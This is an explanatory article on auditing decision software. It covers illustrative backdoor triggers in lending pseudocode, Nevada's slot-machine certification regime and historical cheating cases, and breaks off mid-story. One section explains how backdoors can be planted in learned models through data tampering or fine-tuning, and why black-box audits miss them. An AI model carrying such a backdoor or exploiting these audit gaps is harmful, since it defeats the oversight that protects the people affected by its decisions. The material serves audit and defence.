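# Auditing automated decision software for backdoors and glitches, and why learned models are harder to audit

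## Decision software, backdoors and glitches: the basic terms

Decision software is a program or model whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person or a payment. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) lists several decisions that computers have taken over from people: counting votes, approving loans and credit cards, choosing taxpayers for audit, and granting or refusing visas. The program inside a slot machine is also decision software because it determines whether a bet wins.

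An audit is an organised check of whether such software does what its owner claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits more broadly, as a process in which a qualified party gathers evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An auditor of decision software may be looking for a backdoor, a hidden hack or a glitch. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody planted and that stays hidden until a particular input appears. A hidden hack is an unauthorised change that somebody made after the software was approved and then concealed. A glitch is an unintended error that produces wrong decisions under some conditions.

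### Source code, executable and specification

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. The computer does not usually run this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of machine instructions that the computer can run. Compiled code is very hard for people to understand, which makes it a good place to hide a malicious flaw, as Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) point out in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. Their example is Ken Thompson's 1984 design for a compiler that adds a secret way in to an operating system's password check while translating it. An auditor who has read every line of the source code therefore still has to show that the executable is a faithful translation of it.

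A program's specification, which is separate from the program itself, sets out what the program should do. Kroll and colleagues describe a specification as a set of invariants, which are facts about a program's behaviour that hold for every input. Without a specification, an auditor can report what a program does but has no basis for calling any of it wrong.

### One lending rule in three versions

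Suppose a lender has a short written rule: approve a loan if the applicant's monthly income is at least three times the monthly repayment and the applicant has no recent default. "Recent" needs a number before anyone can program it; say 24 months. The clean program then looks like this:

```
approve if   income >= 3 * repayment
       and   no default in the past 24 months
otherwise refuse
```

An applicant with no defaults who earns 1,200 a month and would repay 400 gets the loan, but she would not get it if she earned 1,100. One invariant of this program is that nobody with a default in the past 24 months gets a loan.

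Here is the same program with a planted clause:

```
approve if   (income >= 3 * repayment
              and no default in the past 24 months)
        or   reference number ends in [secret string]
otherwise refuse
```

Ordinary applications get the same answers as before. But anyone who knows the string, and can get it into the reference number, receives a loan regardless of income and history, so the invariant about defaults no longer holds. The string is the trigger, which is the input, or feature of an input, that sets off a backdoor. If it has six characters, each a capital letter or a digit, there are 36⁶ possible endings, about 2.2 billion, so an honest applicant is very unlikely to match it by chance.

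Landwehr and colleagues use almost the same construction to illustrate what they call a trapdoor. A cash machine should compare the PIN on the card with the PIN that the customer keys in. Adding one "or" to that check makes the machine accept 9999 for every card. They point out that no customer would notice the change but anyone reviewing the code easily would, so a malicious programmer would have to disguise it better.

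Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines a backdoor as having four required parts, and the lending program has all of them. The input source is the reference-number field, where the triggering value comes from. The trigger is the comparison with the secret string. The payload is the step that makes the program skip the income and default tests. The privileged state is the result, an approval to which the applicant had no right. The input source can also be something no one types, such as the computer's clock, in which case the backdoor opens on a certain date.

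In the third version nobody planted anything:

```
approve if   income > 3 * repayment
       and   no default in the past 24 months
otherwise refuse
```

The programmer has typed "greater than" where the rule calls for "greater than or equal to". The program now refuses the applicant with a monthly income of 1,200 and a repayment of 400, though it would approve her with an income of 1,201. Landwehr and colleagues quote a standard engineering glossary that has separate words for the stages of this problem. The programmer's slip is the error, the wrong sign in the program is the fault, and the wrongful refusal is the failure. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if no applicant is exactly at the threshold. But incomes and repayments are often round numbers, so some honest applicants probably will be.

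### Who, when, and what sets it off

The second listing could be either a backdoor that the lender approved without noticing or a hidden hack. Reading it is not enough to tell which, because the two differ in when the clause was added.

| | Who causes it | When it enters | What sets it off | Is it in the approved copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the approved program | A developer, on purpose | Before approval | A trigger that only insiders know | Yes |
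| Hidden hack | Anyone able to alter the installed program, on purpose | After approval | A trigger, or any application at all (changing the 3 to a 2 loosens the rule for everybody) | No |
| Glitch | A developer, by mistake | During writing or later repair | An ordinary input that happens to meet the faulty condition | Yes, unless a later repair introduced it |

Which checks can work depends on the last column. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint. Comparing the hashes of the installed and approved copies therefore exposes a hidden hack in the installed file. It does not expose a fault that was already there when the lender approved the software. Most of the 50 security flaws collected by Landwehr and colleagues began before that point. Of these flaws, 38 entered during development, 3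 during maintenance and 9 during operation, the phase that includes unauthorised changes to installed software. Landwehr and colleagues warn that the collection is not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about software in general.

The "who" column is hard to fill in because an auditor cannot inspect what a developer had in mind. Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as something in the system that the developer knows about and the user does not. On that scheme, a glitch is something in the system that nobody knows about. But a programmer who wanted to turn away borderline applicants could type the wrong sign deliberately and call it a slip. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers regard many of the backdoors in their products as accidents or leftover debugging functions, and they may well sometimes be right. Landwehr and colleagues have a category for flaws that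 are intentional but not malicious, such as a shortcut that a programmer built for testing and forgot to remove.

The distinction between accidental and deliberate faults still affects which remedies to choose. If most faults are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them. Landwehr and colleagues expect those measures to help much less against someone who knows about the review and writes the code to get past it, and they suggest spending on trustworthy programmers and staged break-in attempts instead.

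### The same lender trains a model

Instead of writing the rule by hand, the lender could derive it from records of 50,000 past loans, each listing the applicant's income, the repayment due, any recent default, and whether the borrower repaid the loan. A programmer writes a training procedure, which is a program that fits numbers to these records. It starts with arbitrary numbers, uses them to predict who repaid, measures how far the predictions are from the actual outcomes, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The final numbers are called weights. The weights and the formula that uses them make up a learned model, which is a decision rule produced by fitting numbers to data rather than written by a programmer.

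A very small model might end up like this, with "recent default" counting as 1 or 0:

```
score = 2 * (income / repayment) - 3 * (recent default) - 6
approve if score >= 0
```

The weights are 2, −3 and −6. An applicant without a recent default passes if her income is at least three times the repayment, as under the written rule. With a recent default, she passes if it is at least four and a half times the repayment, so somebody who defaulted last year, earns 1,800 a month and would repay 400 a month gets a loan that the written rule forbids. No one at the lender chose this exception; it arose because the weights were fitted to past loans, and some borrowers of that kind had repaid.

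The lender still has readable source code, but it is now the code for the training procedure, and the numbers 4.5 and 3 do not appear in it. Kroll and colleagues point out that source code for machine learning shows the method but not the rule that the method learned from the data. Two lenders could run the same training program on different records and end up with different rules. With only three weights, a patient reader can still work out the rule and state it in a sentence. A neural network, which passes its input through many layers of weighted sums with further operations between them, may have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can work out a rule from them in this way.

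A trained model can have each of these kinds of fault too, though there is no longer an "or" to look for. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists tampering with the training data and backdoors introduced through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, among the ways such systems go wrong. In both cases the planted behaviour ends up spread across the weights. A glitch might come from training records that include hardly any self-employed applicants, so that the scores for that group are close to guesswork. A hidden hack could replace the file of weights and leave the program around it exactly as the lender approved it.

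### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect the code or the weights. For a neural network, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines white-box access to include the activations (the intermediate values the network computes), the gradients (how much the output would change if a given number changed slightly) and permission to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between.

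Authors define these kinds of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, and typically leaves out the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data. Casper and colleagues assign both source code and training data to a separate category, outside-the-box access, which also covers documentation and the developer's own test results. The difference matters for the lender's model because an auditor who has the weights but not the 50,000 loan records cannot search those records for false entries. A reader who sees "white-box audit" on a certificate therefore learns little unless the auditor lists what she received.

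An auditor's access tends to depend on their position. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own staff may see everything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider grey-box access the most common in practice. A lender that rents a scoring model from a vendor would have this kind of access, because it can see its own logs and settings but not the model's weights, so it could not show the weights to an auditor.

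Researchers disagree somewhat about how useful black-box access is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least this access, because outputs are evidence about the particular system and show how it would behave in use. Casper and colleagues object that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers must guess which ones matter, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Both seem right about the lending program. A tester who tries round figures will soon find the boundary error, but she could submit applications for years without including the secret string.

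### Three questions for an audit

However much access the auditor has, an audit of decision software has to establish whether the rule is right, whether it contains anything hidden, and whether the audited version is the one in use.

For the hand-written program, the auditor can address the first question by comparing the program with the specification, and the version with the wrong sign fails. Kroll and colleagues note that applying a policy consistently does not make it good, so a program can pass this check and still follow a bad rule. The trained model has no written rule, so the auditor can compare it only with whatever requirements the lender is willing to state. For example, the small model lends to some people with recent defaults. This is a mistake if the lender still holds to its old policy, but perhaps not if it trained the model to find a better one, and the auditor cannot decide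 that for the lender.

To answer the second question, the auditor has to show that the program contains no hidden behaviour. A program can give the right answer to every application she tries and still contain the planted clause. A check for hidden behaviour can also wrongly flag clean programs or models, and the share of clean ones it flags is its false-positive rate. The number of backdoors a check finds means little without this rate, since a check that flagged everything would find them all.

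The answers to the first two questions depend on the third, which people often overlook. Kroll and colleagues observe that no matter how open a lender is about its rule, applicants can still wonder whether the lender used it in their own case, and that verifying an algorithm's properties is pointless if nobody can show that the algorithm made the decision. An auditor with access to the installed files can settle much of this by hashing them, provided that she covers all of them. If the lender's program reads the number 3 from a separate settings file, somebody can change the rule without changing the executable's hash. Hashing also works on a file of weights.

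It does not help a lender when the vendor runs the model on its own machines and sends back only scores. Vendors update such models without notice, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list model-version attestation, meaning proof of which version gave a particular answer, as an open problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

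## How casino regulators check slot-machine and video-poker software

Regulators of gambling machines have had to answer all three questions for decades. Nevada adopted its rules for approving such machines in 1989 and last amended them in August 2026. Two state bodies apply them. The Nevada Gaming Control Board investigates companies and examines machines, and the Nevada Gaming Commission writes the regulations and can make the final decision. To see how the system works, suppose a manufacturer wants to put a new three-reel slot machine into a Las Vegas casino.

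### What the machine must do

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) uses the term control program for any software that affects whether a wager wins or loses. The term covers software that generates random numbers, turns them into reel positions or cards, decides whether the result wins, and handles payment. It also covers software for accounting, detecting errors and checking other software. It excludes pictures and sounds unless a player needs them to understand the game or its result.

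For every bet it offers, the machine must have a theoretical payback of at least 75 percent of the money wagered. This figure comes from the odds and prizes, not from what the machine has paid so far. Every possible outcome must be available at the start of each game, so the program may not withdraw the jackpot for an hour after somebody wins it. The machine also may not alter any function based on its actual hold, which is the share of wagers it has kept, so it must keep offering the same odds even if it has paid out more than expected.

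Because video poker imitates a live card game, regulators also require each card to be as likely to appear as it would be in that game, or the manufacturer must disclose the difference to players. With an ordinary 52-card deck, the first five cards make a royal flush once in 649,740 hands on average, and a video-poker machine has to match that. To make a game pay out less, a manufacturer will normally lower the prizes, which players can read on the screen, rather than change the deck.

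A machine with the correct payback can still have other problems. *Gaming Regulation and Mathematics* (Cabot and Hannum, 2002) describes the Board's 1988 complaint against the manufacturer Universal Distributing of Nevada. Most slot machines choose a position for each reel and then check whether the combination wins. Universal's machines first decided whether the player had won. After a loss, they chose what to display from tables of losing combinations in which jackpot symbols came up unusually often, so players kept seeing what looked like a near miss. Universal admitted that its machines worked this way but argued that no rule forbade it. If the machines paid back the correct share of the money, a check of the payback alone would have found nothing wrong.

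### The payback of a small paytable

Suppose each reel of the new machine has ten equally likely stops: one seven, two bars, three cherries and four blanks. Three reels give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally likely combinations. A game costs one credit.

| Result | Combinations out of 1,000 | Prize in credits | Chance × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 200 | 0.200 |
| Three bars | 8 | 25 | 0.200 |
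| Three cherries | 27 | 10 | 0.270 |
| Exactly two cherries | 189 | 1 | 0.189 |
| Anything else | 775 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 0.859 |

The payback percentage is the sum of the last column, 85.9 percent, and the machine passes. If the manufacturer cut the prize for three cherries from 10 credits to 5, the payback would fall to 72.4 percent and the machine would fail. Cabot and Hannum treat the share the casino keeps as the price of the game. Here it is 14.1 percent, so a player who bets a dollar a game at 325 games an hour, the speed in their examples, pays about $46 an hour on average.

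This calculation is exact only if every stop has a one-in-ten chance. Cabot and Hannum distinguish between proofs based on probability theory, which are certain if their assumptions hold, and statistical evidence from observed play, which is never certain. An auditor needs both, because she can calculate the payback from the paytable but has to check separately whether the machine picks its stops fairly. In video poker, the payback also depends on which cards the player keeps, so the testing company Gaming Laboratories International asks manufacturers for any calculations they have of the return under the best possible play (GLI, 2016).

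### Licence and laboratory

Only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new machine. Anyone else who writes a control program for use in Nevada also needs a licence, unless they are an independent contractor working for a licensed manufacturer. The manufacturer must review a contractor's code before submitting it and keep a record of what each contractor wrote for at least five years. If the Commission finds a contractor unsuitable, no new machine containing that contractor's code can be approved, and machines already approved may lose their approval. Landwehr and colleagues suggested spending money on trustworthy programmers as a defence against deliberate flaws, and Nevada has in effect made a version of that advice law.

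The manufacturer then takes the machine to an independent testing laboratory, a private company registered with the state. The laboratory must not have a financial interest in any manufacturer or casino operator, or help design the products. An employee who joins from a manufacturer must wait a year before testing anything she worked on there. The Board must approve the laboratory's test methods before they are used, and can enter the laboratory's premises at any time.

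The laboratory signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of its knowledge the machine meets Nevada's requirements. Its report must list any problems found and how the manufacturer resolved them, any change the manufacturer failed to mention, and the hash that every relevant file will have after installation. The laboratory must also attest that the source code it reviewed produces software materially identical to the version it tested.

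Nevada used to do this testing itself. The trade report *Gaming labs ready as Net poker nears* describes the handover to private laboratories, which happened in 2012 according to the dates in the regulation. Mark Lipparelli, then the Board's chairman, said 10 to 15 percent of the equipment brought to the state laboratory failed. The figure doesn't show how serious the faults were, but it suggests that manufacturers' own checks missed many of them.

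The weak point of the new arrangement is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. In Card Player's *Nevada takes big step toward private testing of gaming devices, regulator says*, Lipparelli worried that paid consulting could make it unclear who was designing the product. The current regulation still allows laboratories to consult for manufacturers, as long as they do not suggest how to design or program anything. A laboratory that passed bad machines would risk its registration, but it would also risk losing customers if it became known for failing too many. The Board's inspections of laboratories have to outweigh this pressure to pass machines.

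### Submission, evaluation and field test

After receiving the certification, the manufacturer applies to the Nevada Gaming Control Board. The Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) require a deposit of at least $13,000, against which the Board charges $200 an hour for a new machine. The manufacturer submits the mathematics of every paytable and anything else the Board needs to verify each payback percentage. It also submits a compliance report that explains how the machine meets each rule. It describes how the machine and each control program work, in both technical and everyday language, and signs the description under penalty of perjury.

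The Board has wide powers to evaluate the machine for itself. It can demand two working models, take them apart, destroy components, and make the manufacturer pay for an outside expert. According to the submission instructions, however, staff normally confirm only that the submission is complete and that the laboratory certified the machine properly. How much further the Board looks seems to depend on the case.

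After the evaluation, the Board sends the manufacturer a report explaining how the machine works, with no opinion on whether to approve it. Within 15 business days, the manufacturer must certify under penalty of perjury that the explanation is correct, after making any needed corrections. The Board then has a sworn specification of the machine, which most audits of decision software lack. The Board's chair can later revoke the approval if the machine does not work as certified, without having to prove that anyone intended the difference.

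The chair may also require a field test in a working casino for up to 180 days, with a possible extension of 90 days. Neither the casino nor the manufacturer may play the machine during the test, and the manufacturer may not change it without permission. A manufacturer can avoid the test by showing that a jurisdiction with similar standards has approved the machine and that at least ten of the machines have run there in compliance for at least 30 days. Another route, called New Innovation Beta, lets players use a machine before a laboratory has certified it. The casino must tell players that the machine is not yet certified, and a laboratory must certify it before final approval.

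These checks are slow. In The Nevada Independent's *Regulators told Nevada 'is no longer the gold standard'*, the manufacturer Acres complained that field trials often took six to 24 months and that each correction made during a trial took another four to 12 weeks to certify. Acres has an interest in faster approval, but it also said that all new products have flaws and that field trials reveal many of them, which is a fair argument for holding the trials.

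### Changes after approval

Any change to a control program counts as a modification and normally needs a new laboratory certificate and written approval from the chair. The manufacturer must describe each change in complete English sentences, and the Board does not accept an automatic version-control log instead. The laboratory compares this description with what it finds, so it can notice a change the manufacturer left out.

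If a machine has a fault or somebody is cheating it, however, the chair can approve a repair at once, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to send it to a laboratory. Online gambling systems also have a faster route for changes that do not affect how revenue is calculated. For the most minor changes, which include database improvements and operating-system performance updates, the manufacturer only has to notify the Board before installation and then has 180 days to submit the laboratory certificate. During that time the state relies largely on the manufacturer's judgement that the change is minor, so a hidden change could be installed under the same description.

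### Reading the code and testing the numbers

Nevada leaves the details of the laboratory's code review to test methods that the Board approves. Ontario's gambling regulator, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario, publishes more of what it expects. Under AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, a reviewer has to follow the code from the point where it asks for a random number to the point where it determines the outcome. For the small slot machine, the central steps might look like this:

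```
a, b, c = three random numbers from 1 to 10
symbols = reel1[a], reel2[b], reel3[c]
prize   = paytable[symbols]
credits = credits + prize
```

The reviewer checks that the random numbers alone determine the symbols and that no other routine changes or bypasses them. Suppose she finds an extra line that picks a new value for c whenever the machine has paid out more than 5,000 credits that day. The line would break both the rule against modifying the outcome and the rule, which Ontario shares with Nevada, against adjusting a machine in response to its actual hold.

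She then has to find and account for every other place where the program uses the random number generator, such as a bonus round. Ontario also requires the program to scale the numbers correctly, and a glitch can easily occur at this step. Suppose the generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the program picks one of ten stops by dividing the number by ten and taking the remainder. Since 256 is not a multiple of ten, six of the stops come up 26 times in 256 and the other four only 25 times. If the seven is on one of those four stops on every reel, the jackpot comes up about 7 percent less often than the paytable implies.

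Finally, the reviewer looks for any code that could interfere with proper operation, including cheat codes and "Easter eggs", which are hidden features that programmers add for amusement. Code that never runs in normal play is suspect for the same reason. The New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Regulations* (2003) required manufacturers to document any redundant sections of code and warned that poor comments in the source code could seriously reduce confidence in the program. Ontario has a looser standard of independence than Nevada, since it accepts a review either by an accredited laboratory or by people whom the supplier has authorised and who were not directly involved in developing the machine.

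Laboratories read the code that generates the random numbers and also test the numbers themselves. Nevada requires the selection process to pass a chi-squared test at 95 percent confidence. The test compares how often each result occurred with how often it should have occurred. Cabot and Hannum use a die that rolls one to six in order, over and over, to show how little passing proves. Each number appears equally often, so the sequence passes, although anyone watching could predict the next roll. A test of the order of the results would catch this pattern but miss others. GLI's example for a game that draws five numbers calls for 51 million draws, and even that many may never include a rare trigger.

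The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) will tighten the rule for machines approved from January 2027. Those that generate random numbers in software must use a cryptographically secure generator, which is designed so that nobody can predict the next number from earlier ones. The generator must also pass a recognised set of statistical tests.

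### Checking the installed machine

Approval covers a particular set of files, and the technical standards require the machine to check that it still has them. Whenever somebody turns it on, resets it or opens its door, the machine must use hashes to confirm that its programs, data and graphics match the approved ones. It must refuse to run any control program that fails this check. Systems that run games from a central server have to check the server's programs at least every 24 hours, and nobody can gain administrator access alone.

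Machines with alterable storage also have to search that storage for unintended programs or data and stop operating if they find any. Hashing the approved files would not reveal an extra file added beside them.

An inspector can also start a check, using either SHA-1, a standard method that produces a 160-bit hash, or a variant called HMAC SHA-1. The variant mixes a key into the calculation, so the same file gives a different result for each key. If the inspector picks a new key each time, tampered software cannot pass by repeating a stored answer. It could still calculate the right answer from a hidden copy of the approved file, which is another reason to search the storage.

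In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI demonstrated a known weakness in SHA-1 by producing two different documents with the same hash. They constructed both documents themselves, but a thief who wants to replace an approved slot-machine program must match a hash already on record, which is far harder. Nobody has publicly done this for SHA-1, so the weakness gives little help to someone tampering with a machine on the casino floor.

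A dishonest insider at the manufacturer is in a better position, because she could in principle prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash, submit the harmless one and install the other. The harmless version would have to contain some data with no evident purpose, which a careful reviewer might question, and a keyed check with a new key would almost certainly tell the two apart. Even so, recording a stronger hash as well would be a simple way to prevent this attack. The technical standards allow stronger hashes for the start-up check but still require SHA-1 for checks on demand.

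When a machine checks its own software, the result is only as reliable as the checking software, so independent inspection by people helps. The *New York Times* editorial *Gambling on Voting* (2004) described inspectors who arrived at casinos unannounced, compared the chip in a slot machine with the one on file, and shut the machine down if the two differed.

### What monitoring during play can miss

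Payback is harder to predict on machines that involve skill because it depends on how well people play. For each paytable in use, these machines must therefore calculate the actual payback every 10,000 games and compare it with the theoretical figure. If three consecutive results differ from that figure by more than 4 percentage points, the machine must stop until somebody resolves the problem.

How much this rule can detect depends on how far results vary by chance. Assume a game costs one credit and its payouts have a standard deviation of 2 credits, which would be a fairly steady game. The standard error, the typical chance variation in the average over n games, is then

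```
standard error = standard deviation / √n = 2 / √10,000 = 0.02
```

or 2 percentage points. The limit of 4 points is two standard errors away. Treating the averages as normally distributed gives these approximate results:

| True payback compared with theory | Chance that one calculation is outside the limit | Average number of games before the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.6% | 111 million |
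| 2 points lower | 16% | 2.9 million |
| 4 points lower | 50% | 140,000 |
| 10 points lower | 99.9% | 30,000 |

A large error stops the machine within days. But a game that keeps 2 percentage points too much would run for about 2.9 million games on average before it was stopped, or roughly a year of nonstop play at 325 games an hour.

More variable games are even harder to monitor. The three-reel machine in the earlier example has a standard deviation of about 6.9 credits because of its 200-credit jackpot. Even if nothing was wrong, its results would miss the theoretical figure by more than 4 points over half the time. The same rule would stop a machine of this kind with nothing wrong about once every 107,000 games, and attendants would probably learn to ignore the alarm.

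The rule is also bad at catching theft. In 10,000 one-credit games, 4 points is 400 credits, so an insider who used a trigger to win an extra 300 credits in each period would add only 3 points. A single theft of 5,000 credits would raise one result by 50 points, but the machine would keep running unless chance also pushed the neighbouring results over the limit.

Each machine must also keep a detailed history of at least its last ten games and running totals of the money wagered and paid out, which can help where the average does not. A casino that had just lost 5,000 credits would have reason to examine these records.

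### From slot machines to voting machines

Nevada's gaming regulators also advised the state on voting machines. In December 2003 the secretary of state, Dean Heller, chose Sequoia's electronic voting machines over Diebold's. The Las Vegas Sun's *Firm picked for voting machines* reported that one of his reasons was an assessment by Marc McDermott, who led the Gaming Control Board's electronics division and considered the Diebold machine a security threat. According to the Sun, McDermott had examined both machines. CNN's *Nevada improves odds with e-vote* reported instead that he could not take any voting machine apart and relied on existing tests and literature. If CNN was right, McDermott had less access to the voting machines than the Board could demand for any slot machine.

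The 2004 editorial *Gambling on Voting* was about that contrast. It pointed out that Nevada kept copies of all the gambling software in use, while manufacturers of voting machines called their software a trade secret and resisted sharing it with the states that bought it. Voting machines also had no equivalent of the unannounced chip inspections. The security writer Bruce Schneier took up the subject in 2008 in *Comparing the Security of Electronic Slot Machines and Electronic Voting Machines*. One reader commented that slot machines always stay on the casino floor, but voting machines spend most of their time in storage, where tampering is easier to hide.

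In February 2009 Nevada presented its system for regulating gambling machines to US election officials. According to its abstract, *From Standards to Inspection* covers how the state makes sure that the machines operate honestly and accurately, including manufacturer licensing, standards development, equipment testing, continuing inspections and the related costs.

Mistakes are harder to detect in a voting machine than in a slot machine. A casino can check a slot machine's records against the money in it, and a player knows whether she received her prize. A voter cannot tell from the announced total whether the machine counted her vote correctly, and ballot secrecy prevents anyone from tracing the vote back to her. Heller insisted on a printed record that each voter could check, which partly makes up for this. The argument for inspection also applies to software used by lenders and benefits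 offices, since the people it affects can seldom see its mistakes. However, rules learned from data raise problems that slot machines do not.

### The conditions behind the system

Nevada's checks depend on several conditions, and each of them can fail separately:

- The requirements are exact enough for a machine to fail them. An examiner can show that a paytable returns 72.4 percent when the minimum is 75, but she could not do much with a rule that the payback must be "reasonable".
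- Somebody can work out the correct behaviour independently of the program. Without the paytable and the odds, the laboratory would have nothing to compare the machine's results with.
- Reviewers receive the complete source code and can confirm that it produces the installed program. A manufacturer that could withhold one file as a trade secret would have a place to hide a trigger.
- The software stays the same between approvals. A machine that kept rewriting its own rules would soon no longer match the approved hash, and the hash could not show whether the changes were harmless.
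- Inspectors can reach the installed machine without warning. If they had to examine a copy supplied by the casino, they would learn little about the one that players use.
- The people who do the checking do not profit from a favourable result. Nevada meets this condition only in part, because manufacturers choose and pay their laboratories.
- Identifiable people and companies answer for what they submit. A false description can lead to a perjury charge or cost a manufacturer its licence, and the state can take the machine out of use in the meantime.
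- Records survive for long enough to investigate a disputed result. A machine that keeps only its last ten games may have overwritten the relevant one within minutes if nobody stops play.

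## Rigged machines and bugs that passed the casino checks

Several of these conditions have failed in practice. In one Nevada case, an operator allegedly ran altered programs in its machines, and in another, an inspector tampered with the tool his colleagues used to check the machines. An unintentional programming mistake went undetected for about seven years despite laboratory testing and source-code review. Elsewhere, people predicted the numbers that a slot machine or a lottery computer would produce.

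### An operator accused of rigging its own machines

American Coin Machine Company supplied gambling machines to bars and shops in the Las Vegas area. Nevada's regulators accused it of placing rigged slot machines, which in Nevada include video poker machines, at 60 locations in Clark County from 1986 to 1989. The Las Vegas Sun's *Romano contends Board didn't reveal evidence* reports that Frank Romano, one of three partners, signed a stipulated settlement, an agreement that replaces a contested hearing. He gave up his licence and paid a $275,000 fine. The other partners, his father-in-law and brother-in-law, also lost their licences and were fined $362,500 each.

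The settlement did not establish who had known what. Romano later asked the Nevada Gaming Commission to reopen his case, citing a 1989 memo by a Board official. It said that the Board's informant, Larry Volk, had stated that Romano took no part in discussions about the cheating and did not know about the programs used to fix the machines. The state's lawyer replied that Volk had testified only that he didn't know whether Romano was aware. Volk had been murdered after the settlement, so he could not clarify. Romano maintained his innocence until he died in 2012, according to the radio station KNPR (2013). Jeff Burbank, a reporter who had covered the case in a book, read Romano's account and conceded that "we sort of prejudged him". But Romano blamed his partners and did not deny that there had been a fraud, so the evidence that somebody rigged the machines is stronger than the evidence against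 him.

A player could use a rigged video-poker machine for months without suspecting anything. Suppose the program swaps a card whenever a royal flush is about to appear. On a fair machine, a skilled player completes a royal flush about once in 40,000 hands, and a typical prize is 800 times the bet, so the swap takes about 2 percent of everything she wagers.

An inspector should be able to detect this kind of alteration by comparing the installed program with the approved copy. But the inspector has to reach the machine while the altered program is in it, and 60 bars and shops are harder to inspect than one casino floor. The Board relied on an informant instead. Nevada's present approval rules date from the year the alleged rigging ended, though the timing alone does not show that this case prompted them.

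### An inspector who altered the inspection tool

Ron Harris worked in the Board's electronics laboratory. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’* reports that he was one of five people there who reviewed electronic games such as keno, in which players pick numbers and win if enough of them match the draw.

Board agents used laptops to check that casino slot machines were working correctly, and Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed altered software that paid a jackpot after a particular sequence of coin bets, according to the Las Vegas Sun. The sequence was a trigger, so the machine behaved normally for anyone who didn't enter it.

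Harris installed the hacks during the field inspections that were supposed to catch them. A later inspection with the same laptop might not have exposed them, because Harris could have made the laptop report a match. To catch him, the Board needed someone outside his laboratory to check the laptops, or a second tool that he had no part in making.

By late 1994 Harris could also predict the results of some keno and poker machines without altering them, so even an honest comparison with the approved copy would have found nothing. He had access to the source code, which manufacturers had to give regulators for review but did not give to the casinos that bought the machines. The Board needed that access for its audits, but it also gave Harris what he needed to cheat.

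In January 1995 Harris's accomplice Reid McNeal bought ten keno tickets at a casino in Atlantic City, choosing eight numbers on each. One ticket matched all eight and won $100,000. The Review-Journal puts the odds against this at 230,000 to 1, so ten different tickets had roughly one chance in 23,000. Honest players sometimes win at such odds, so the win did not prove cheating. The staff became suspicious because McNeal wanted cash and had no identification. State troopers went with him to his hotel room to get identification, and there they saw Harris with a portable computer and literature about keno.

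Harris was arrested over keno, but the slot-machine scheme soon came out too. According to a chronology in the Las Vegas Sun, the Board had sent the state's attorney general a detailed explanation of it by October 1995. The Las Vegas Sun (1999) credits the discovery to Rex Carlson, who had run the laboratory. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts in 1996, and a Reno judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison.

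Prosecutors used the tax forms of Harris and three companions to estimate the illegal jackpots at $42,000 or more, but said that nobody knew the real total. An investigator concluded that no one else at the Board had taken part, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *AG secretly probed gaming board*. The Board's chairman nevertheless called the case "possibly the most serious cheating effort in the history of gambling", and the Board changed its internal controls.

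### A mistake that reviewers missed for seven years

International Game Technology released version 5.0 of its Game King video-poker machine in September 2002. The program contained subtle errors that neither laboratory testing nor source-code review had caught. As the company reused the code in later versions, the errors spread to 99 programs in thousands of machines.

The Game King let players choose how much each credit was worth. Under unusual conditions, a player could win a hand at a low value and then get the machine to pay for the same hand again at a higher one. A much simpler program can show how such a mistake gets through:

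```
when the player bets:    stake = chosen credit value
when the machine pays:   prize = credits won * chosen credit value
```

The second line should multiply by the stake. But both versions give the same prize unless the player changes the credit value between the bet and the payment, so a tester who plays ordinary hands will always see correct prizes. The Game King's errors were harder to find than this one, because they had an effect only after a complicated series of actions. The casino also had to have turned on Double Up, an option to bet one's winnings at double or nothing that most casinos left off.

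Checking the odds could not reveal the fault, because the paytable and the deck were both correct. Checking the program's hash could not reveal it either, because the installed program was the approved one. The reviewers needed an invariant, that the machine pays for each hand once and at the value the player bet, and a way to test it under every combination of options. Reviewers of later versions may also have concentrated on what was new and looked less closely at code that had already passed.

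A player named John Kane came across the fault in April 2009, when a machine at the Fremont casino in Las Vegas awarded him more than $1,000 for a hand he had not played. He told an attendant, who thought he was joking and paid him. Kane called his friend Andre Nestor, and together they learned to repeat the result.

Four machines at the Fremont that normally earned the casino $14,500 a month lost $75,000 in May. A manager guessed that Double Up was involved and turned it off. This stopped the losses but didn't explain them, and Kane and Nestor went to other casinos. In July the head of surveillance at the Silverton casino noticed that Kane had won two jackpots in a row with exactly the same cards.

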